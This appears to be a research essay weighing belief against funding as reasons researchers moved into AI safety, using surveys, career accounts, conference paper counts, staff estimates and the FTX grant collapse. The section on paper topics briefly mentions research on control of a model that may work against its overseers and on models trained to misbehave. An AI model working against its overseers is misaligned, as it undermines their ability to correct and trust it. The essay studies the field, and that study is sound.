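The experienced professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* mostly gave moral reasons for changing careers, such as concern about catastrophe and a sense of responsibility that parenthood had strengthened. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, which is better evidence of their conviction than the reasons they gave.

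But five interviewees also linked the growing interest to disruption in government, nonprofit and technology jobs, which had left experienced people looking for work with a mission. Someone who has just lost a $300,000 job no longer has that salary to give up. She may sincerely say she came because of AI risk, but she might have stayed in her old job if she hadn't lost it. Few of these interviewees were machine learning researchers, but a company scientist who lost her job would be in the same position.

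### What people in the field credit

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people whose careers it expected to do a lot of good. The foundation invited 242 people whom it or its advisers had picked, offered each $200, and received 217 responses. Most worked on, or planned to work on, AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism movement. According to Open Philanthropy, 39% had a doctorate or were studying for one, and machine learning researchers were only part of the group.

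Respondents listed what had most increased the good they expected to do. Many answers were general, such as a supportive family. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that, among the more specific influences connected with effective altruism, organisations received about 40% of the credit, conversations and other direct contact with particular people 30%, and books, blog posts and other writing 15%. Personal contact seems to matter a good deal, which supports the approach of grantmakers who spend time talking to professors.

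Open Philanthropy's own ranking depended heavily on how it asked the question. It reports that it came first or second when respondents judged a list of 34 influences, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Respondents knew the foundation would see their names, and some may have wanted to please a possible funder. The list may also have reminded people of help they had forgotten. Rose couldn't tell which method was more accurate.

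Neither ranking measures how much money influenced people. When a respondent said a nonprofit had changed her career, the nonprofit got the credit even if Open Philanthropy had paid for her job there. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how much respondents had allowed for this. OpenAI also did well on some measures, mainly because its employees said that working there had increased their impact. The job itself influenced them, but their answers don't show whether salary, colleagues or computing power made it valuable.

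In spring 2024, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30, whom they recruited mainly through LessWrong. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* covers the researchers' temperament but not jobs. The researchers placed a high moral value on compassion, and more than 70% were extremely patient about money, meaning they would wait for a larger payment rather than take a smaller one immediately.

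Patience could make switching easier, because many of the drawbacks come early and the benefits come later. But Berg and colleagues don't report how other machine learning researchers would have scored on the same questions, and many of them may be just as patient, having spent years on a doctorate. The published findings also don't show whether anyone joined the field because of pay or a job offer.

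### Five researchers who switched

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, describes his change of mind in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a 2013 talk at a London art gallery, he listed the arrival of superintelligent AI as a candidate for the biggest event in humanity's future. He came to think that his field was wrong to build machines that pursue fixed objectives, because people can't specify their objectives completely. The reasons he gives are intellectual, and he already had tenure. Open Philanthropy's grant of about $5.6 million came later, in 2016, and helped him start the Center for Human-Compatible AI and fund its students and staff.

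Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley, working on software that writes programs automatically. On his website, he says he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was really important, and so moved to Russell's centre at the start of his fourth year. Shah gives belief as his reason, but the centre was only about a year old and depended on philanthropic money. Without the centre, he would have had to find another supervisor who accepted the topic or wait until he finished his doctorate.

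Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had known the arguments about AI risk for many years before he worked on the subject. In June 2022, he announced that he would take a year's leave to study the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. He said in a talk that November that research needs either experiments or a clear mathematical theory, and that AI safety had long seemed to him to lack both. Language models had made experiments possible. A job offer and better research questions therefore seem to have mattered more than a new belief about the risk. Aaronson also kept his professorship, so he gave up much less than if he had left a permanent job.

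Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gives the clearest account of a sudden change of belief. In a 2023 essay, he wrote that he had read about the danger years earlier but hadn't taken it seriously enough. ChatGPT convinced him that human-level AI could arrive much sooner than he had thought, and he worried about his children's future. He also wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work might cause harm. His nonprofit, LawZero, started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. The money let him hire a team, but it came two years after he changed his mind, so it can't have caused the change.

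In his public message about leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, John Schulman cited both alignment and a return to hands-on technical work as reasons. He added that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. He had already done some alignment work at OpenAI, so he was only partly a newcomer. He left Anthropic soon afterward, which shows that even a sincere explanation may not predict how long someone will stay.

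None of the five gave pay as a reason for taking up alignment. Three were tenured professors who could do so without giving up a secure job, and Schulman could have had a well-paid job almost anywhere, so their accounts are weak evidence about how pay affects a young researcher who needs an income or a company scientist who would have to take an 80% pay cut. But foundations or companies paid for the groups that four of them joined or founded, and for Aaronson's year at OpenAI. Belief may explain why these researchers wanted to do the work, but money helped determine where they could do it and how many others they could bring along.

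### Why the answers favour conviction

People generally prefer to say they took a job because it was important rather than because it paid well. Employers in AI safety encourage this by looking for commitment. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people involved in hiring described questions about values that rewarded familiarity with the community, such as knowing its vocabulary and attending its events. One candidate had tried describing the same experience differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence. After several interviews, candidates may have repeated a story about their motives so often that they believe it.

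The bias can also go the other way, because the the motives people admit to depend on the year and the audience. Before 2023, a researcher whose colleagues thought AI risk was science fiction might have preferred to say she found the problems interesting. A company scientist can still find it easier to tell her old team that she received a good offer than that she fears their work is dangerous.

People may also misreport how open they were to these ideas when they were younger. In the 2020 survey, respondents had first heard about effective altruism or related ideas at 20, on average, but thought 16 would have been the best age. Open Philanthropy warned that respondents might want to seem as if they had always been sympathetic, or might remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their present ones.

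The most serious gap is the lack of data on people who didn't switch. Rose describes the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories", and Berg and colleagues surveyed only people already in the field. Gates reached people outside the field but asked about interest rather than real applications and offers.

Opinions about what the field lacks also depend on who is asked. *Survey of AI safety* includes the opinion that talent, not funding, is the main constraint, but experienced candidates who have spent hundreds of hours looking for a job would probably disagree.

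A list experiment can get more honest answers about money. Surveyors randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees four reasons for taking a safety job, such as the colleagues or the research problems, and the other sees the same four plus the pay. Respondents report only how many reasons applied to them, so nobody has to admit to caring about pay. If the first group averages 2.1 reasons and the second 2.5, pay mattered to about 40% of people.

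This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If the number of reasons varies by about one from person to person, a survey of 125 people would have a margin of error of around 35 percentage points either way. A useful version would need more than 1,000 people, who would be hard to find in a field as small as alignment.

A survey of machine learning researchers in general could be larger, and would include people who have never considered switching to alignment. It could ask each person to choose between their present job and a hypothetical alignment job, varying the salary, topic and contract length at random, much as Myers and Tham varied the size and length of grants. The answers would show how many more researchers choose alignment as the pay rises, including among those who doubt the risk. None of the interested researchers who replied to Gates had acted on their interest within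 six months, so the survey should also check what each person had done a year or two later.

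## Publications, headcounts and withdrawn money

Conference papers are dated, and counting them doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. They can therefore help show whether researchers started working on safety before or after funders offered to pay for it.

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

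| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences grew more than fourfold between 2019 and 2025, so the share is a better guide than the number of papers. The share closely matches the count in *Whose Safety?*.

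### Who paid for the papers

The researchers behind the count also searched the full text of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The language model then classified each mention as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing reference. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had more than a passing reference to a name on the list, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 with available text.

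Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point. But about 600 papers across all the years had a link, which implies that roughly a third of those from 2020 to 2025 did. The share has therefore roughly halved since then, although the number of linked papers has risen. Most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible tie to the organisations that set out to build the field.

Authors acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy in 120 of the papers, from the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and from the Future of Life Institute in 8. The yearly number of safety papers rose by 269 between 2023 and 2024. Even if all 120 papers with Open Philanthropy funding had come out in 2024, those grants would explain less than half of the rise.

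The search misses some of the money, so this is weaker evidence that money mattered little than it looks. Its makers estimate that they overlooked about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would only raise the 2026 share from 16% to about 17.5%. Gaps in the list could matter more, because it concentrates on safety funders and may leave out public ones. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. A professor with one of those grants might thank only the National Science Foundation, and her paper would count as unlinked even though a safety funder helped pay for it.

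Money can also influence a paper that no safety funder paid for. A doctoral student on an ordinary university stipend may write about alignment because she wants a company job that pays $350,000. Her paper has no link to a safety organisation, but she would have chosen another topic if the job didn't exist. Checking where first authors went to work after publishing unlinked papers would show how common this is.

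### Old work under a new name

The language model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so an author could move a paper into the safety class by describing it differently. Interpretability, the largest topic with 657 papers, is especially hard to separate because explainable AI often uses similar methods but belongs to a different class. Adversarial robustness, with 298 papers, was an established subject before most of its authors had heard of alignment. *You should go to ML conferences*, an essay that encourages safety researchers to attend, estimates that safety concerns now partly motivate hundreds of papers. Some of those authors have surely changed their research, while others have changed only how they introduce it.

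The topics most distinctive of safety organisations hardly appear. The count includes nine papers on control, which means containing a model that may be working against its overseers, and five on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Safety organisations publish much of this work as reports and blog posts, so a count of conference papers understates it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if most newcomers made the short, easy moves described earlier.

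Growth looks much smaller under a broader definition. *AI safety*, a page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, while the conference count found 585 safety papers in the same years. ETO's American total grew by 66% over the period and its Chinese total by 365%, but the number of safety papers at the conferences multiplied by 41. Much of the field already existed in 2019 under ETO's broader definition.

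ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of safety articles, and they are also among the largest producers of AI research overall. Researchers at such places can add safety research without changing employers or even most of their work.

Paper counts are also a poor guide to how many people have switched. Suppose the 804 unlinked papers from 2026 had four authors each, and a typical author worked on 1.5 of them. About 2,100 people would have written them. If each gave a tenth of their time to the subject, the field would have gained the equivalent of about 210 full-time researchers, but nobody would have switched in the strict sense.

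### Counting people instead

The estimated number of staff grew much more slowly than the number of papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from the same author's 2022 estimate of 300. Over those three years, the number of safety papers at the conferences grew more than 15-fold.

The two counts differ mainly because the headcount covers people at organisations known for safety. Its author found these organisations through searches, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made an intuitive guess for each. A Stanford student who writes one paper on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) adds to the conference count but not to the headcount, and the opposite is true of a full-time theorist who publishes only on forums. It is hard to believe that the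 listed staff wrote all the papers, because their output would then have risen from one paper for every six people in 2022 to more than one per person in 2025.

The headcount also contains errors. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there estimated 18. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, because the author kept finding groups that had existed all along. Judging by the size of past revisions, this reader thought the latest total might be 50% to 100% too low. If the 2022 estimate missed a larger share of the field than the 2025 one, the true number of people less than doubled.

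The author's graph of earlier years is less reliable still, because it uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since it began. It therefore shows 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in total, while the graph shows about 50.

The list is more useful for showing where people work. Its entries add up to 243 people at organisations that started in 2023 or later, or 40% of the 2025 total of 604. The largest of these organisations is the UK institute, with 50. The older organisations employ 361, about 60 more than the whole field's estimated staff in 2022. So about four-fifths of the increase since 2022 is at employers that didn't exist when ChatGPT came out. Some of those employers hired from older groups, which then filled the vacancies. But the figures are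 consistent with the idea that the number of full-time researchers depends on someone creating posts, even though the number of papers can grow without new posts.

### The order of events

Philanthropic money came first, by several years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017, and that funders linked to effective altruism alone spent about $40 million in 2019. Yet safety papers made up only 0.7% of accepted papers in 2021. Funding had grown by a large proportion, but it produced only a small field while few machine learning researchers took the risk seriously.

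The events of 2022 and 2023 were much closer together.

| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opens | Money rises |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX goes bankrupt and the fund's staff resign | Money falls |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Belief, and the models available |
| March 2023 | Open letter calls for a pause in AI development | Belief |
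| 24 April 2023 | UK government announces £100 million for a taskforce | Money and posts rise |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google; experts sign a statement on extinction | Belief |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces its Superalignment team | Posts rise |
| 25 October 2023 | Frontier Model Forum announces a $10 million fund | Money rises |
| 14 December 2023 | OpenAI announces $10 million in Fast Grants | Money rises |

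The biggest proportional jump in papers, from 101 to 370, came between the 2023 and 2024 conferences. Authors submit papers months before a conference. Deadlines for the 2023 conferences ran from September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to May 2023, and those for the 2024 conferences ran from September 2023 to May 2024.

The new programmes of late 2023 can explain very little of the jump in papers in 2024, though they may have contributed to papers in 2025. Neither the Frontier Model Forum's fund nor the Fast Grants existed when authors submitted to ICLR 2024, and OpenAI was still taking applications for the Fast Grants in February 2024, the month of the ICML deadline. Grants from 2022 could have contributed to the jump, since experiments take a year or so, but Open Philanthropy's 120 acknowledgements over eight years suggest that it paid for only a modest part of it.

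Belief explains the timing better, as does the hope of a job at a company that had just become famous. But ChatGPT and its successors also changed what researchers could study. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download, which let academics examine the inner workings of a fairly capable system on their own machines. If belief alone had driven the jump, work on the theory of alignment should have grown as well. The count includes just 27 papers in eight years on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason. In most of the large topics, researchers experiment on models. Conferences prefer experiments, which explains some of the difference, but many authors may have entered the field because they could now run experiments.

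Earlier money also helped to produce the change in belief. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, was an Open Philanthropy grantee, so a researcher who took up alignment after reading the statement was responding partly to grants from before 2023. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, argues that the foundation's early commitment raised awareness of the risk and meant that experienced people were ready when governments became interested, though as its chief executive he has an interest in that conclusion.

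### A year of high concern and scarce grants

Belief in the importance of alignment research and funding for it usually rise together, so their effects are hard to tell apart. For a few months after November 2022, belief rose while funding fell. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt 19 days before ChatGPT was released, and its charitable arm collapsed too.

The FTX Future Fund had been open for nine months. It had planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion, and had awarded $160 million by September, according to Fortune (2022). Most of that went to causes other than AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that AI safety received about $32 million from the fund between February and August 2022, a rate of roughly $55 million a year. The same author estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, spent about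 $46 million on AI safety in 2023.

The fund's popularity is some evidence that money attracts people. Its first open call drew more than 1,700 applications across all its causes, at a time when few people outside the field worried about AI. The fund supported 69, or 4%.

Anthropic received a much larger sum. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, citing The New York Times, reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations connected with AI, including $500 million to Anthropic. That was an investment, and the managers of the bankruptcy later sold the shares to other buyers, so Anthropic didn't have to give the money back. The collapse mainly hurt people on grants, while Anthropic's safety researchers kept their jobs.

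Open Philanthropy was short of money too. Berger writes that its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell, and then recovered half of the loss. That November, in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, the foundation warned that it would have to raise its standard for grants. It paused most new commitments on long-term risks, including AI. When it lifted the pause early in 2023, it estimated that about 55% of its spending on these causes over the previous 18 months would have met the new standard.

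Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022 and put on hold about 40% of the grants that still qualified, choosing the weakest. By July 2023 it had about $1 million in reserve, enough for one month. It accepted 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, but only 19% over the following 11 months.

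More people were asking for support while less was available, so the number of grants must have limited many of them. Applications didn't fall after FTX collapsed, as they should have if the supply of money alone determined how many people wanted to work on long-term risks. But most of the rise from 35 to 69 came before ChatGPT, when effective altruism seemed rich and funders were encouraging people to apply. Some of the 90 must also have come from people seeking to replace lost FTX money, who would have raised the total even if nobody new had become interested. The fund also supports work on other risks, so the figures don't measure interest in AI alone.

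### What became of the grantees

Many grantees lost money they were counting on, and others worried about having to return what they had spent. Under American law, a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover payments from the 90 days before it failed, in this case those made since 13 August 2022. Earlier grants were also at risk, because managers can go back two years for gifts that a company made while insolvent or to defraud its creditors.

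The best-documented departure is Korbinian Kettnaker's. He began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000 for fees and living costs but hadn't yet paid. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding. Howcroft (2023) reports in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that he couldn't, and that he left on 1 February. He asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the year.

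Kettnaker's case shows that belief does little to help a student who can't pay his fees. But he was a philosopher starting a degree, not an established machine learning researcher, and he may have found another way into the subject after leaving Cambridge. Howcroft also counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000, most of whom presumably had salaries to fall back on.

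Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, won $1.5 million for work on alignment theory, one of the larger awards to an academic. He was still in the field in 2026, when he published his collection of problems for other mathematicians. As a professor, he could continue without the fund's money, although his students might have needed it.

The Center for AI Safety also survived. FTX had paid it $6.5 million, and PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that in October 2023 the exchange's new managers asked for information about the payments. But Open Philanthropy had given the centre $4 million that April, a month before the centre published the extinction statement. BERI, a charity that supports university groups working on existential risk, returned all its FTX money.

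For others the uncertainty lasted two years. *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 post from a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team, says the managers had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, and many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters asking for repayment. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A researcher deciding in 2023 whether to leave a secure job for a grant would have known that a funder could stop paying and also ask for its money back. That risk probably put off newcomers more than people who had already switched.

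### Who replaced the money

Soon after the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help but warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction. Besides grants to organisations, it eventually gave individuals $753,162 for career transitions, enough to support 15 people for a year at $50,000 each.

Smaller funders filled part of the gap. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, from late 2023, lists five grantmakers that had started that year. Four of them planned to give between $8.5 million and $9.7 million in total, some of it from already active donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose totals include one of the five, expected to raise its giving from about $18 million in 2022 to between $30 million and $42 million. One of the new funders received around 600 applications and another around 500, and each could support only a small proportion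 of them.

By July 2023, people who had complained for years about a shortage of good projects were reporting a shortage of money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* quotes a researcher, Wentworth, who wrote that the change had happened within a month or two, though he relied mostly on what others had told him. An estimate from the same month suggested that the main philanthropic funders would give about 30% less to AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. According to the post, the exact figure is doubtful, but spending was probably lower.

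Philanthropic grants weren't the only source of income, though. Companies were hiring throughout 2023, and the British government had started to, so the collapse probably did less damage than it would have two years earlier.

### Did anyone leave?

There is no sign of a large exodus. Safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023, and the estimated headcount doubled by 2025. But growth can hide departures. If 30 of the 300 people in the field had left in early 2023 and 60 had arrived, the total would have risen by 10% without revealing that anyone had left.

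Only three of the 70 organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had closed or stopped technical work, all in 2024. Lack of grant money doesn't seem to have been the main cause in any case. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute after a long dispute over its administration, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from research to advocacy, and the head of a New York University group went to Anthropic. However, the list comes from web searches done in 2025, which easily miss a small group that ran out of money in 2023 and let its website lapse. It also barely covers independent researchers, who depended most on grants.

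No systematic follow-up of the Future Fund's grantees seems to exist. Even if most stayed, that would be better evidence about committed people than about potential recruits, because the fund had selected its grantees partly for their concern about the long-term future, so they had good reason to look for other support or accept less. Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in the same payout report that many good projects could no longer afford their previous stipends, and wondered whether to cut pay across the board and lose some talent as a result. An unpersuaded researcher who had come for the money would be more likely to return to her old field, but nobody has counted how many such people there were.

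Later withdrawals of money provide less evidence. Another employer was hiring when OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, and it is too early to know how the cancelled Alignment Project round affected the people waiting for it.

### Records that could separate belief from money

When FTX collapsed, some Future Fund grantees had already received their money, while others, like Kettnaker, had only been promised it. All of them had convinced the same funder within a few months, so someone could still compare the two groups. If the unpaid grantees were much less likely to be doing alignment research two years later, money kept people in the field. If there was no difference, conviction or other funders kept them there. Archived copies of the fund's website name many of the grantees, and their publications and later jobs are mostly public. Anyone making the comparison would need to check that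 the fund hadn't paid its best applicants first, and find out which paid grantees later returned their money.

The Long-Term Future Fund has a second set of records that is better suited to studying people who narrowly missed a grant. The fund rates applications numerically, and at the end of 2022 it raised the rating needed for a grant. Bergal and colleagues estimate that 28% of the grants it made earlier that year would have fallen below the new threshold. The fund would therefore have approved an application with a middling rating in the summer but rejected it in the winter, for reasons unrelated to the applicant.

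OpenAI released ChatGPT after the first group applied and before the second did, so a direct comparison would mix the effect of losing money with the effect of rising interest. Highly rated applicants won grants in both periods, so comparing them across the two periods can correct for the rise in interest. The next table uses invented figures for the share of applicants doing alignment research 18 months after they applied.

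| Rating | Applied in mid-2022 | Applied in early 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 60% (funded) | 50% (refused) | −10 points |
| High | 70% (funded) | 80% (funded) | +10 points |

Among the highly rated, the share rose by 10 points as interest in AI grew. If that growing interest affected both groups equally, the middling group's share should also have risen by 10 points. It fell by 10 instead, so losing the grant lowered the share by 20 points. With about 70 people in each middling group and 175 in each high one, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 19 points, so the fund could only just detect a 20-point effect. Combining its records with those of other funders would give a clearer answer.

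Both comparisons cover only people who had already applied. Far more people write safety papers without a safety grant. To study them, a researcher could start with the authors in the conference count, find those who published several papers on other subjects before 2022, and check whether most of their work over the next three years was on safety. This would give an estimate of how many people switched, rather than just a count of papers. The researcher could then check whether each person who switched wrote a safety paper before or after getting a safety grant or job.

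The order alone wouldn't show whether an author wrote that first paper out of concern or in the hope of being hired. To find out, someone would have to survey machine learning researchers about their beliefs and job plans before they changed subject, then follow them for several years. Gates's follow-up came closest, but it lasted only six months and ended before ChatGPT appeared.
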